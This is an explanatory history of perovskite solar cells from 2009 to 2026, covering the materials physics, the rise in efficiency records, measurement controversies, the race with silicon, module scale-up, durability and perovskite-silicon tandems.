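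Meanwhile the Oxford group was removing the porous structure that dye-based cells require. Ball, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Low-temperature processed meso-superstructured to thin-film perovskite solar cells*, cut the highest processing temperature for the absorber layer from 500 °C to below 150 °C and reached 12.3% efficiency. They also found that a flat perovskite film turned almost every absorbed photon into collected charge. Later that year Mingzhen Liu, Michael Johnston and Snaith evaporated the ingredients in a vacuum chamber, which gave a more even flat film than spin coating did at the time. Their cell passed 15%, so four years after perovskite first replaced a dye, the best cells no longer needed the porous structure.

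### Why the material works

A good absorber has to catch the light in a layer thin enough for the charges to escape from it. For light of one colour travelling once through a film:

Share of light absorbed = 1 − exp(−αd)

Here d is the thickness and α is the absorption coefficient. Park collects measurements of α for methylammonium lead iodide that range from 25,000 to 89,000 per centimetre for orange-red light. At a mid-range value of 50,000, a film half a micrometre thick absorbs 92% of the light in one pass, and the metal at the back reflects most of the rest for a second pass. Silicon wafers in ordinary cells are more than a hundred micrometres thick.

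The charges then have to cross that half micrometre before they recombine. The distance they typically cover is the diffusion length:

Diffusion length = √(D × τ)

D, the diffusion coefficient, measures how quickly charges spread out, and τ is their average lifetime. In 2013, a group at Oxford and another in Singapore measured diffusion lengths in perovskite films. They coated a film with a material that removes either electrons or holes, excited it with a laser pulse and watched the glow fade. Charges that reach the coating stop contributing to the glow, so the more the coating speeds up the fading, the farther the charges can travel.

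The diffusion length was about 100 nanometres in films of the pure iodide and more than a micrometre in the Oxford group's films made with some chloride, with a diffusion coefficient D between 0.01 and 0.05 square centimetres per second, according to *Time-resolved imaging of non-diffusive carrier transport in long-lifetime halide perovskite thin films* (2019). At those values of D, a diffusion length of one micrometre requires a charge lifetime between 0.2 and 1 microsecond. Lee, Maeng and colleagues call the report of these measurements the decisive publication of the period, because conventional theory predicted that defects in such a film would destroy the charges within nanoseconds.

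Later measurements disagreed about the distance. *Direct Observation of Long Electron-Hole Diffusion Distance in CH3NH3PbI3 Perovskite Thin Film* (2015) found lengths on the micrometre scale in the pure iodide too, and single crystals have given values above 175 micrometres. The results vary partly because films differ and partly because the method assumes that the coating removes every charge that arrives. If the coating removes charges slowly, the delay is counted as slow diffusion and the calculated length is too short. The longer values fit the performance of flat cells better, because with a diffusion length of 100 nanometres most charges would not have crossed the film.

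Lifetimes this long are surprising in a film that crystallises from a drop of solution. Makers of silicon and gallium arsenide cells need very pure ingredients and high temperatures, and perovskite films contain far more defects than those materials can tolerate. The usual explanation is that the defects do little harm. When an atom is missing from gallium arsenide, the broken bonds leave energy levels deep inside the band gap, where an electron can drop into one and then recombine with a hole. In lead halide perovskites, the orbitals at the top of the lower band are antibonding, meaning they weaken the bonds between lead and halogen. Breaking those bonds tends to leave levels close to the edge of the gap or outside it, where they trap few charges. Yin, Shi and Yan found this pattern when they calculated the levels of the most common defects.

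Physicists still dispute how far this "defect tolerance" goes. Another proposal is that the soft lattice bends around each moving charge and shields it from defects. Zhang and colleagues calculated that defects in perovskites capture charges about as fast as those in conventional semiconductors, and Lee, Maeng and colleagues treat the question as unresolved. The later history of the cells supports a modest version of defect tolerance. Cells with crude films exceeded 10% efficiency despite their defects, but researchers gained several more percentage points by removing or neutralising the defects.

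The band gap is also adjustable, unlike silicon's. In methylammonium perovskites, it widens from about 1.55 eV to 2.3 eV as bromine replaces iodine. Replacing methylammonium with formamidinium, a slightly larger organic ion, narrows the iodide's gap to about 1.5 eV, closer to the ideal of 1.34 eV for a single absorber.

### Solvents and ingredients, 2014 to 2016

Sang Il Seok's group at the Korea Research Institute of Chemical Technology (KRICT) set most of the records over the next few years. Its first advance was a way to make smooth films in one step. The group dissolved the ingredients in a mixture of two solvents, one of which, dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO), binds to lead iodide and slows crystallisation. It then spread the solution on a spinning plate and dripped toluene onto it. Toluene doesn't dissolve perovskite, but it washed out the remaining solvent and left an even layer, which turned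 into large, closely packed crystals when heated. Cells made this way reached a certified efficiency of 16.2%.

Small changes in chemistry had large effects at this stage. In a two-step process that Park describes, lowering the concentration of methylammonium iodide from 0.044 to 0.032 moles per litre cut the current density from 22.8 to 12.8 milliamperes per square centimetre. The weaker solution produced crystals several micrometres across, but they glowed faintly and unevenly, a sign of strong recombination.

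KRICT then changed the composition. Formamidinium lead iodide has the better band gap, but at room temperature it tends to turn into a yellow form that is useless in a solar cell. The reason is partly geometric. Chemists estimate whether a set of ions will form a perovskite from their radii:

Tolerance factor = (r_A + r_X) ÷ [√2 × (r_B + r_X)]

A value of 1 means that the A ion fits its gap exactly, and perovskites usually form between about 0.8 and 1.0. Formamidinium lead iodide lies near the upper end, where other crystal structures can form instead. Adding a smaller A ion lowers the average value. Seok's group mixed 85% formamidinium lead iodide with 15% methylammonium lead bromide, which kept the black form stable, and obtained a certified efficiency of 17.9%. Late in 2014 the group reached 20.1% with a film made almost entirely of formamidinium lead iodide. To make it, they first deposited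 lead iodide with DMSO molecules between its layers. Formamidinium iodide then replaced the DMSO, so the film hardly swelled as it reacted.

In 2016 Michael Saliba, Grätzel and colleagues added caesium, the smallest of the three A ions, to the mixture. Batches became more consistent, and the best cell reached a stabilized efficiency of 21.1%, which fell to 18% after 250 hours of operation. By then KRICT and the Korean university UNIST held the certified record of 22.1%.

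### Doubts about the measurements

As the efficiencies rose, many researchers began to doubt them. To measure a cell, a laboratory sweeps the voltage from zero up to the open-circuit value, or back down, and records the current. A silicon cell gives nearly the same curve both ways. Perovskite cells often gave a higher efficiency on the downward sweep, and the difference changed with the speed of the sweep and the conditions the cell had been kept in during the previous minutes. Snaith's group described this behaviour, called hysteresis, in detail in 2014. By then, many groups had published efficiencies from a single, often favourable, sweep.

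Hysteresis arises mainly because some of the ions in a perovskite can move. Iodide ions hop into vacant sites nearby and drift through the film over seconds, much more slowly than electrons. At a high voltage they settle into an arrangement that helps charges leave the cell. During a quick downward sweep they have no time to rearrange, so the cell briefly produces more power than it can sustain. Hysteresis also depends on the contacts. Some cells show almost none because little recombination occurs where the film meets the neighbouring layers, but their ions still move, which may affect how long the cells last.

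To correct the problem, laboratories began to wait for a cell's output to settle before recording it. They either held the cell at the voltage of maximum power or stepped through the voltages, pausing at each one. Snaith told Xia and Hu that his group introduced such steady-state measurements for perovskites and that all record efficiencies now rely on them. In the meantime, the US laboratory's chart labelled its perovskite points "not stabilized". The Solar Cell Efficiency Tables later accepted perovskite results only from quasi-steady-state measurements, and in 2015 journals of the Nature group introduced a checklist for authors covering sweep direction, masks, cell area and the number of cells tested.

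For perovskite cells, "stabilised" has a narrower meaning than for amorphous silicon cells, which are measured after 1,000 hours in light. A stabilised perovskite efficiency is one that has settled over some minutes, so it does not indicate how the cell will perform a month later.

The small size of the record cells was another concern. The 20.1% cell measured just under 0.1 square centimetres and the 22.1% cell less than 0.05, so neither met the one-square-centimetre minimum for a class record. In 2015 the best certified cell above that minimum, from a group at Japan's National Institute for Materials Science, had an efficiency of 15.0%, about five points below the small-cell record. The gap had narrowed by 2017, when a paper from Seok's group reported a certified efficiency of 22.1% for small cells and 19.7% for cells of one square centimetre.

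Reported efficiencies could also be those of the best cell rather than the average. In 2014 Yang Yang's group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), reported a cell with an efficiency of 19.3%. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2015), in *Recent progress in efficient hybrid lead halide perovskite solar cells*, use this figure as the endpoint of the rise from 9.7%. But the cells in the UCLA study averaged 16.6%, and the best one was not certified, so it never set a record on the chart.

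These problems make individual values from before about 2016 unreliable, perhaps by a few percentage points in bad cases, but they do not cast doubt on the overall rise. Later measurements were stricter, so correcting the early values would mostly lower the start of the curve and make the rise steeper.

### Surfaces, 2017 to 2019

By 2016 the best films absorbed most of the light they could use, and the remaining losses were largely at the surfaces. The outermost layer of a perovskite crystal lacks some of its iodide and organic ions, and these gaps trap charges, as unfinished bonds do on silicon. Jingbi You's group at the Institute of Semiconductors in Beijing coated the finished film with phenethylammonium iodide, an organic salt. Its organic ions were too bulky to enter the crystal, so the salt stayed on the surface and filled the vacant sites. In 2019 the group reported a certified efficiency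 of 23.3%. The cell's voltage was 1.18 volts, about 94% of the theoretical maximum for its band gap.

KRICT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) raised the record to 24.2% and then, in the summer of 2019, to 25.2%. They combined surface treatment with a better electron-carrying layer of tin oxide, grown in a chemical bath. The cell measured 0.094 square centimetres.

The electrical values of the main cells show where the gains came from:

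| Year | Laboratory | Voltage (V) | Current density (mA/cm²) | Fill factor | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Toin University | 0.61 | 11.0 | 57% | 3.8% |
| 2011 | Sungkyunkwan University | 0.71 | 15.8 | 59% | 6.5% |
| 2012 | Sungkyunkwan University and EPFL | 0.89 | 17.6 | 62% | 9.7% |
| 2013 | EPFL | 0.99 | 20.0 | 73% | 15.0% |
| 2014 | KRICT | 1.06 | 24.7 | 77% | 20.1% |
| 2019 | KRICT and MIT | 1.18 | 25.1 | 85% | 25.2% |

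The 2013 cell was measured in slightly weaker light, at 96% of the standard intensity. Current, voltage and fill factor all improved up to 2014. After that the current hardly changed, and the last five percentage points of efficiency came almost equally from voltage and fill factor. The voltage rose by 120 millivolts in those years. By Green's rule that every 20 millivolts halves recombination, this amounts to about six halvings, assuming similar band gaps. Silicon researchers had needed far longer for a comparable gain of 88 millivolts, from 1976 to the 25% cell.

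Lifetimes also improved, but mostly in cells other than the record ones. In 2016 Saliba and colleagues added rubidium to the mixture, and cells with a protective polymer layer kept 95% of their efficiency through 500 hours of full light at 85 °C. In 2019 a KRICT group reported a sealed cell that kept 95% after 1,370 hours of light at room temperature, which is less than a year's worth of full sun in most places. Snaith dates another improvement to about 2017, when his group found that cells lasted much longer with the hole-carrying layer at the bottom and the electron-carrying layer on top. The group moved about 90% of its work to this design, although the older one was still more efficient.

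### Why the work went so fast

A perovskite experiment is short and needs little equipment. Kim and colleagues made methylammonium iodide by stirring the ingredients in an ice bath for two hours, evaporating for an hour, then washing and drying the product. They mixed the perovskite ingredients overnight in a warm solvent. The titanium dioxide layers take a few hours in a furnace at about 500 °C, and the perovskite itself takes 15 minutes at 100 °C. A student can therefore test an idea within days, on dozens of cells at once. By contrast, III-V researchers in the 1980s had to grow each stack one atomic layer at a time in a specialised reactor.

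Such quick trials made unplanned discoveries more likely. One of Snaith's students tried combinations of lead and tin salts with iodide, bromide and chloride because the group didn't know which would mix. Lead chloride with a large excess of methylammonium iodide produced films with big crystals and few active defects. The Oxford group later measured the long diffusion lengths in this kind of film. Snaith says that experts in perovskite chemistry would never have tried that recipe.

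Short, cheap experiments do not fully explain the rise. Researchers made dye-sensitised and organic cells with similar equipment, and those cells gained about 0.2 percentage points a year up to 2008. Unlike those cells, perovskite cells already worked with a fairly rough film, so each improvement in the chemistry produced a visible gain in efficiency instead of being hidden by other losses.

Nearly everything else in perovskite cells also came from earlier devices. The porous titanium dioxide dated from 1991 and the solid hole conductor from 1998. Burschka and colleagues made their spiro-MeOTAD more conductive with a cobalt compound that had recently worked well in dye cells. When they announced their 15% cell, Nanowerk's *New record efficiency for dye solar cells* (2013) still described it as a "solid-state Dye Solar Cell" and named Dyesol as the supplier of its titanium dioxide paste. Organic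 solar cells and electronics contributed other contact materials, including the polymer PEDOT:PSS and the fullerene PCBM, which Snaith's group used in its first cells with a reversed layer order.

Miyasaka, Park, Grätzel and Snaith all came to perovskites from dye-cell research. Many researchers in organic photovoltaics followed after 2012. Snaith recalls that nearly everyone in that field switched, which is an exaggeration, since organic cells kept improving. Park counted about 1,300 papers on perovskite cells in 2015 alone. The perovskite groups thus began the climb from 3.8% with two decades of work on contacts already done and many researchers who knew how to use those contacts. Unlike the builders of the first III-V tandems, though, they had to learn about their absorber as they went.

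### The first point on the chart

Perovskites entered the chart in 2013 with a certified 14.1% cell from EPFL. The chart leaves out the 2.2% bromide cell, the 3.8% and 6.5% liquid cells, and the solid cells of 2012 because none of them had the certificate that NLR requires. Certifying the liquid cells would have been nearly impossible, since they would have failed long before reaching the test laboratory.

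| Period | Efficiency | Points per year | On the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2013 | 3.8% to 14.1% | 2.6 | Only the endpoint |
| 2013 to 2019 | 14.1% to 25.2% | 1.9 | Yes |
| 2009 to 2019 | 3.8% to 25.2% | 2.1 | In part |

The chart omits the years when perovskite cells were least efficient and improved fastest. Perovskites spent at least three years behind the best dye-sensitised, organic and amorphous silicon cells and passed them only around 2012 and 2013, but on the chart they appear to start ahead of all three. The chart also slightly understates their average pace. Over the full decade they gained 2.1 percentage points a year, four times the long-run rate of CIGS and faster than the 1.3 points a year that amorphous silicon gained in its best six years.

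The starting value also depends on how the first cell was classified. The 14.1% cell had a porous titanium dioxide film and a hole conductor from dye-cell research, and its makers called it "perovskite-sensitized". If the chart's keepers had counted it as a dye-sensitised cell, that category's record would have risen from about 12% to 14.1%, and no new line would have begun in 2013. They gave perovskites their own line, and the flat cells soon justified that decision. By the end of 2019 the line had reached 25.2%, about one and a half percentage points below the best silicon cell and four below gallium arsenide.

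## 2020 to 2026: perovskite cells draw level with silicon in the laboratory

After 2019 the record for single-junction perovskite cells kept rising, but in smaller steps. The Korean university UNIST reached 25.5% in 2020, and the Institute of Semiconductors in Beijing reached 26.0% in 2023, as pv magazine reported. By May 2025 the US chart showed 26.95%, and Hainan University (2025) announced a cell with 26.92%. Soochow University and UNSW followed with 27.3%. The Chinese company SolaEon then reached 27.87%, according to pv magazine, and another Chinese company, Huarou PV, reached 27.98%. In July 2026, Version 68 of the tables listed a Hainan University cell at 28.0%.

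The last few steps are smaller than the measurement uncertainty, which was 0.6 points for the Soochow cell, but the whole rise from 25.2% to 28.0% is much larger. Cells of one square centimetre improved even more, from 19.7% in 2017 to 26.9% in 2025, narrowing their gap with the small cells from 2.4 points to 0.4.

How much progress slowed depends on how it is measured. An ideal cell with a band gap of 1.5 eV, about that of formamidinium lead iodide, would be roughly 32% efficient. The last column shows how much of the remaining distance to that limit researchers covered in an average year.

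| Period | Small-cell record | Points per year | Share of remaining distance covered per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2015 | 3.8% to 20.1% | 2.7 | 13% |
| 2015 to 2019 | 20.1% to 25.2% | 1.3 | 13% |
| 2019 to 2026 | 25.2% to 28.0% | 0.4 | 7% |

Since 2019, the record efficiency of perovskite cells has risen about a seventh as fast as in the early years when measured in percentage points, but half as fast when measured as a share of the remaining gap to their limit. Perovskite cells are now about four percentage points below that limit. The record gallium arsenide cell is about as far below its own, although development of gallium arsenide cells began half a century earlier.

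The 26.9% cell of 2025 produced 8% more current per unit area and 2% more voltage than the 25.2% cell of 2019. Its fill factor was lower, at 82.3% compared with 85%, which is unsurprising in a cell ten times larger.

### Inverted cells and self-assembled contacts

Most of the best cells in 2019 still had the hole-carrying layer on top. The usual material for it, spiro-MeOTAD, needs lithium salts to conduct well, and these salts attract water. Inverted cells, with the hole-carrying layer at the bottom, avoid this problem, but the materials then available for that layer caused more recombination, which lowered the voltage.

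Nickel oxide was one of these materials. *Defect Passivation Strategies in Halide Perovskite Solar Cells and LEDs*, a 2026 review, describes how Boyd and colleagues traced the loss to a chemical reaction. Some nickel sites on the oxide's surface take protons from the perovskite's organic ions and oxidise its iodide. The reaction leaves a layer rich in lead halide, which increases recombination and obstructs the holes. When the group added extra organic iodide to replace what the reaction consumed, the voltage rose from 0.90 to 1.15 volts.

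Self-assembled monolayers removed much of the inverted design's disadvantage. Each molecule has an acid group at one end, usually phosphonic acid, that binds to the transparent electrode, while the other end accepts holes from the perovskite. The molecules arrange themselves into a layer about one molecule thick, so it absorbs almost no light and adds little resistance. Chemists can change the hole-accepting end to match a particular perovskite.

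In *Limiting phosphonic acid interlayer–perovskite reactivity to stabilize perovskite solar modules*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that molecules in these layers that are bound only loosely to the electrode keep acidic protons. These protons speed up the oxidation of iodide and the breakdown of formamidinium in the perovskite, especially at high temperatures.

On the other side of an inverted cell, electrons usually leave through a layer of C₆₀, a ball-shaped carbon molecule that bonds only weakly to its neighbours. Researchers therefore passivate the top of the perovskite before adding the C₆₀. Many use ammonium salts, such as the phenethylammonium iodide in the 2019 cells, but at high temperatures their ions can spread through the cell. *Molecular Engineering of Terminus, Conjugation, and Energetics for Thermally Stable Inverted Perovskite Solar Cells* describes one remedy, replacing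 the charged ammonium end of the molecule with a neutral carbamate group.

Nanjing University and the manufacturer RenShine Solar tried lead carboxylates instead of ammonium salts, according to pv magazine's *Chinese scientists achieve record-breaking 24.0% efficiency for large-area perovskite solar modules* (2026). The average lifetime of the charges rose from 264 to 706 nanoseconds. After 1,300 hours in hot, damp air, modules with lead carboxylates had lost 2% of their initial efficiency, compared with 39% for modules with ammonium salts.

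### An AI-guided search for contact molecules

*Finding better photovoltaic materials faster with AI* (Schreiber, 2025) describes how researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Helmholtz Institute Erlangen-Nürnberg used machine learning to look for better hole-carrying molecules. They began with about one million virtual molecules that chemists could make from commercial ingredients. They picked 13,000 at random and calculated properties such as energy levels and shape. From these they chose 101 that differed as much as possible, and a robotic system made them and tested them in otherwise identical cells.

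Researchers trained a model on the results, and it proposed 48 more molecules. Some were chosen for their high predicted efficiency, and others because their predictions were uncertain and testing them would improve the model. One of these molecules raised the efficiency of a reference cell by about two percentage points, to 26.2%. The model also favoured some chemical groups, such as amines, that chemists had overlooked.

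The search needed only about 150 molecules. Schreiber writes that such results would typically take hundreds of thousands of experiments, but that estimate is for an unguided search, and experienced chemists do not choose molecules at random. Pascal Friederich of KIT said that the team was certainly close to the best molecule among the million. Whether he is right depends on how well a model trained on 101 molecules predicts the behaviour of molecules that nobody has made. The study is good evidence that AI can speed up the choice of a contact material, but it did not raise the efficiency record. Its best cell was less efficient than the 26.95% cell on the US chart a few months later.

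### Silicon's own gains

Silicon cells also improved. The Japanese company Kaneka had held the record since 2017, and LONGi took it in 2022 and has since raised it several times. These were the main steps:

| Date | Efficiency | Maker | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 26.7% | Kaneka | Heterojunction, rear contacts |
| November 2022 | 26.8% | LONGi | Heterojunction, contacts on both sides |
| 2024 | 27.3% | LONGi | Heterojunction, rear contacts |
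| January 2025 | 27.8% | LONGi | Hybrid, rear contacts |
| January 2026 | 28.04% | LONGi | Hybrid, rear contacts |
| April 2026 | 28.13% | LONGi | Hybrid, rear contacts |
| September 2026 | 28.29% | LONGi | Hybrid, rear contacts |

In a heterojunction cell, thin films of amorphous silicon passivate the surface of the crystalline wafer and keep the metal away from it. Placing the contacts on the rear lets in more light, because metal on the front shades the cell. LONGi's hybrid design adds contacts made at high temperature with a very thin oxide and a layer of polycrystalline silicon. In AAP's *LONGi EcoLife Series Module Top TaiyangNews Global Ranking*, the company describes the design as combining heterojunction passivation with the better light collection of rear contacts.

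The electrical values in the 2025 edition of the tables are consistent with this. The 27.8% cell has a slightly lower voltage than the heterojunction cell of 2022, 745 millivolts instead of 751, but 3% more current and a higher fill factor. It has almost the same current as UNSW's 25% cell of 1999, but 39 millivolts more voltage and a fill factor of 87.5% instead of 82.8%. By Green's rule of thumb, the added voltage means that recombination fell to about a quarter of its level in the 1999 cell.

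The silicon record rose by only 0.1 points between 2017 and 2022, then by 1.5 points in less than four years. At 0.4 points a year, this recent pace matches the average for perovskites since 2019 and is about three times silicon's own pace from 1989 to 2008. Perovskites therefore caught up more slowly than their own line suggests:

| Date | Perovskite, small cell | Silicon | Silicon's lead in points |
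|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 25.2% | 26.7% | 1.5 |
| Mid-2023 | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.8 |
| Mid-2025 | 27.3% | 27.8% | 0.5 |
| July 2026 | 28.0% | 28.1% | 0.1 |
| September 2026 | 28.0% | 28.3% | 0.3 |

The best perovskite and silicon cells are level within the measurement uncertainty, although the perovskite cells are far smaller. Perovskites had passed silicon's earlier record of 26.7% by May 2025, but silicon had also improved. LONGi's silicon cell of January 2026 reached 28.04%, slightly above the 27.98% that Huarou PV claims for its perovskite cell. Perovskite-Info's *Huarou PV claims single-junction perovskite efficiency of 27.98%* reports a shareholder's claim that this was the first perovskite cell to beat all single-junction silicon cells, but the comparison was with a 27.9% LONGi cell from 2025.

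There is no direct evidence that competition from perovskites pushed silicon manufacturers to work harder, although the timing would fit, since silicon's gains sped up when perovskites were about a point behind. Other explanations have better support. Panasonic had already combined a heterojunction with rear contacts in its 25.6% cell of 2014, when perovskites were far less efficient. Silicon manufacturers also compete closely with each other. LONGi announced its 28.13% cell a few hours after its rival Trina Solar announced 28.0%, according to pv magazine's *Longi announces world record efficiency of 28.13% for silicon solar cell* (2026). The cells also lead to products, such as the modules of more than 700 watts that LONGi presented with its September record, which use the same technology, according to 每日经济新闻. Perovskites may even have encouraged silicon research because the two materials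 can be combined, as LONGi does when it puts perovskite on top of its silicon cells.

### From cell to panel

To make a thin-film panel, manufacturers use a laser to divide the coated layers into narrow cells, which they connect in series. The cells' voltages add up, while the current stays as low as that of one cell. This reduces losses, because the power lost to resistance grows with the square of the current. The 810-square-centimetre module from Nanjing University and RenShine produces 53.5 volts and 0.436 amperes, so it probably has about 45 cells at 1.2 volts each. A single cell of the same area would carry nearly 20 amperes.

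The cuts leave some area that produces no power, and a poor strip limits the current through all the others. The perovskite film therefore has to be uniform across the whole panel. Spin coating does not work at this size, so manufacturers often spread the solution through a long slot and dry it in a vacuum chamber. They also have to control how the crystals form over a much larger surface.

| Device | Area | Efficiency | Maker | Date |
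|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0.05 cm² | 28.0% | Hainan University | July 2026 |
| Cell | 1.02 cm² | 26.9% | Soochow University, UNSW and a partner | March 2025 |
| Minimodule, nine cells | 19.5 cm² | 23.9% | Microquanta | March 2025 |
| Submodule | 676 cm² | 23.5% | UNSW and UtmoLight | October 2026 |
| Module | 810 cm² | 24.0% | Nanjing University and RenShine | August 2026 |
| Module | 0.72 m² | 19.3% | RenShine | July 2026 |
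| Module | 0.72 m² | 22.0% | Nanjing University and RenShine | August 2026 |
| Full-size panel | 2.81 m² | 19.6% | UtmoLight and UNSW | November 2026 |
| Silicon panel, for comparison | 1.9 m² | 26.4% | LONGi | April 2026 |

Perovskite efficiency falls by 8.4 percentage points, or 30%, from the smallest cell to the full-size panel. LONGi's silicon loses only 6% of its efficiency from cell to panel.

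Several of these results are labelled "world record", which is possible because records are kept by category. Heynes (2026), in *UNSW and UtmoLight set 23.5% efficiency record for large-area perovskite solar submodule*, reports that the October device beat the previous benchmark by 0.6 points, although RenShine's larger one had already reached 24.0%. In the Solar Cell Efficiency Tables, devices of 200 to 800 square centimetres are submodules and larger ones are modules, so the two devices belong to different classes. UNSW and UtmoLight, a Chinese manufacturer, replaced the nickel oxide layer in their device with a hole-collecting contact that forms directly during fabrication.

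The same partners then made the full-size panel. 刘's *大面积钙钛矿太阳能电池光电转换效率创新高* (2026) reports that the UNSW team had expected an efficiency of 18% to 19% at that size. Joule Post's *Perovskite Solar Module Efficiency Hits 19.6% as UtmoLight and UNSW Scale Up* (2026) reports that Fraunhofer ISE tested the panel at maximum power for 300 seconds, during which its efficiency varied by no more than 0.1%. The world-record claim comes from UtmoLight itself, which has not published a certificate.

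Panels are improving faster than cells. The efficiency of UtmoLight's full-size panels rose from 16.1% in November 2024 to 17.0% in May 2025 and 19.6% in November 2026, or about 1.7 points a year. The company attributed an earlier result, 18.1% on 0.72 square metres, to fewer defects in the film, finer control of the process and better equipment, according to pv magazine's *UtmoLight pushes perovskite PV module efficiency to 18.1%* (2025).

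RenShine's work also shows how much better the best module can be than the average. The Nanjing team and RenShine made 150 modules of 0.72 square metres each, which averaged 144 watts. That corresponds to an efficiency of 20.0%, two percentage points below the best module.

### How long the cells last

Manufacturers commonly guarantee silicon panels for 25 years or more, while the longest of the recent perovskite tests ran for about three months. *New molecular spacer improves performance of large‑area perovskite solar modules* (Peleg, 2026) describes modules that ran for 2,000 hours at 75 °C. *Vapour-assisted surface treatment for highly stable fully printed carbon-electrode perovskite solar modules* (2026) describes printed modules with carbon electrodes that ran for about half as long at 65 °C. The table also includes the carbamate cell and the RenShine modules.

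| Device | Conditions | Hours | Initial efficiency kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sealed cell with carbamate | Maximum power at 85 °C, in argon | 1,500 | 96.7% |
| Large-area modules | Continuous operation at 75 °C | 2,000 | 95.6% |
| Printed carbon-electrode modules | Maximum power in full light at 65 °C | 1,020 | Nearly all |
| RenShine modules | Maximum power | 2,200 | 96% |

These tests are much harder than those of 2019, when a good cell ran for 1,370 hours at room temperature. But the test conditions differ too much to rank the results. Testing in argon, for example, protects a cell from the oxygen and moisture it would be exposed to on a roof.

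By a rough calculation, if RenShine's modules kept losing 4% of their efficiency every 2,200 hours, they would have less than half of it left after 25 years in a sunny place. Such a place receives about 1,700 hours' worth of full sunlight a year, so 2,200 hours is equal to about 16 months. To keep 85% of their efficiency for 25 years, the modules would have to degrade about five times more slowly. The actual loss could be smaller, because many cells lose efficiency fastest at the start, or larger, because panels outdoors heat up and cool down every day, which steady laboratory light does not reproduce.

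RenShine's modules also exceeded the requirements of IEC 61215, the standard qualification test for solar panels. They showed negligible losses after 300 cycles of heating and cooling and kept 95% of their performance under ultraviolet light. The standard is meant to catch early failures, so passing it does not establish a 25-year lifetime.

Central Asia Climate Portal's *Chinese researchers develop perovskite solar module with 22% efficiency* reports that RenShine's panels produced more electricity per unit of area than silicon panels beside them in a three-month trial at a solar plant. pv magazine instead reports a higher "specific energy yield", which usually means energy per watt of rated power. pv magazine's version is more plausible, because good silicon panels are rated above 22% efficiency. Three months is too short to test the panels' durability.

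### Production

UtmoLight began production in February 2025 at a factory in Wuxi with a capacity on the scale of a gigawatt a year. One gigawatt is two million 500-watt panels. Silicon manufacturers make well over 500 gigawatts of panels a year, so a one-gigawatt factory running at full capacity would add less than 0.2% to world output. Actual production may be lower, particularly in a new kind of factory.

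Hairen Tan of Nanjing University, whose group works with RenShine, names three obstacles to commercial use in *Industrially viable manufacturing for commercial perovskite photovoltaic modules* (2026): toxic solvents, uneven films on large panels and limited reliability. His group has developed a less hazardous solvent system that also lets manufacturers coat the panels in ordinary air.

Perovskite panels on the market will also be less efficient than the records. The 500-watt panel that UtmoLight exhibited in June 2026 has an area of 2.81 square metres, which gives an efficiency of 17.8%. LONGi's best mass-produced silicon panels exceed 25%. A buyer would need about 40% more panel area with perovskite for the same power, so the panels would have to be considerably cheaper or offer some other advantage. UtmoLight's second product of 2026 is a 4-kilogram, 0.72-square-metre panel for roofs that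 cannot carry much weight.

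## 2015 to 2026: perovskite and silicon combined in one cell

Perovskite can be useful alongside silicon, without replacing it. A silicon cell wastes much of the energy of blue and green light as heat, and a perovskite layer on top can convert part of that energy into electricity instead. Tandem cells of this kind have been more efficient than the best silicon cells since 2018, and their record efficiency is now 35.5%.

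### How the two layers share the light

The best partner for silicon has a band gap of about 1.7 eV, according to *Characterizing Fill Factor Limitations in Perovskite-Silicon Tandem Solar Cells* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Replacing some of the iodine in a perovskite with bromine gives it this band gap. The perovskite then absorbs blue, green and most red light, and lets deep red and infrared light through to the silicon. A green photon of 2.3 eV loses 0.6 eV as heat in the perovskite but would lose 1.2 eV in silicon.

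Most record tandems have two terminals, one at the top and one at the bottom. The layers are therefore in series, like those of III-V stacks, and must carry the same current. Electrons from one layer recombine with holes from the other at a junction between them. Unlike recombination inside an absorber, this step is necessary because it links the layers. Each electron that flows through the external circuit has gained energy from two photons, one in each layer, so the layers' voltages add.

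Green and colleagues list two LONGi cells that illustrate the effect:

| | Silicon cell | Perovskite-silicon tandem |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.745 V | 1.997 V |
| Current density | 42.64 mA/cm² | 21.08 mA/cm² |
| Fill factor | 87.5% | 82.8% |
| Efficiency | 27.8% | 34.85% |

The tandem's two layers divide the photons almost equally, so its current is about half that of the silicon cell. The silicon layer supplies roughly 0.73 volts, slightly less than it would in full light, and the perovskite supplies the other 1.27 volts. The tandem therefore has 2.7 times the silicon cell's voltage at about half the current, which raises the product of the two by about a third. Its fill factor is lower, so its efficiency is only a quarter higher.

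An uneven division would waste current. If the perovskite produced 23 milliamperes per square centimetre and the silicon 19, the tandem could carry only about 19, or 10% less than with an even split. The loss of power would be a little smaller, because a mismatch raises the fill factor, as Wang and colleagues point out.

Because of this requirement, theoretical output peaks sharply at a perovskite band gap of about 1.71 eV, according to *Perovskite/silicon tandem solar cells* (2020). With a narrower gap, the perovskite absorbs too much of the light and the silicon produces too little current. In *Detailed-balance efficiency limits of two-terminal perovskite/silicon tandem solar cells*, Neder, Tabernig and Polman (2020) calculate that a thinner perovskite layer can correct this by letting more light through. At a gap of 1.5 eV, the best thickness is about 280 nanometres.

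Some tandems avoid the problem by using four terminals, two for each layer. The layers can then carry different currents, but the cell needs extra transparent electrodes and wiring.

### The limit and the remaining losses

Estimates of the efficiency limit for perovskite-silicon tandems differ because they include different losses. The usual figure is about 43%. Neder and colleagues calculate 45.1% for ideal layers, ignoring Auger recombination in the silicon. *Relaxed current matching requirements in highly luminescent perovskite tandem solar cells* (2020) gives 42.0%, based on measured absorption and recombination rates in perovskite films and published values for silicon.

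Wang and colleagues compared the record tandem with an ideal one. The record cell lost 2.35% of its potential efficiency through imperfect current, about 7% through voltage and 10.7% through fill factor. The small current loss shows that designers have nearly solved the problem of dividing light between the perovskite and silicon. Much of the remaining loss occurs because charges leave the perovskite too slowly through the contact layers, and some recombine on the way. The group suggests using contact layers that carry charge out faster.

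### From 13.7% to 35.5%

The first two-terminal perovskite-silicon cell appeared in March 2015. *A 2-terminal perovskite/silicon multijunction solar cell enabled by a silicon tunnel junction* (Mailoa, Bailie and colleagues, 2015) reported an efficiency of 13.7% on one square centimetre. The team, from MIT and Stanford, joined the layers with heavily doped silicon. Mailoa told AIP Publishing that the physical concepts already existed for other multijunction cells, so the team only had to find the right materials.

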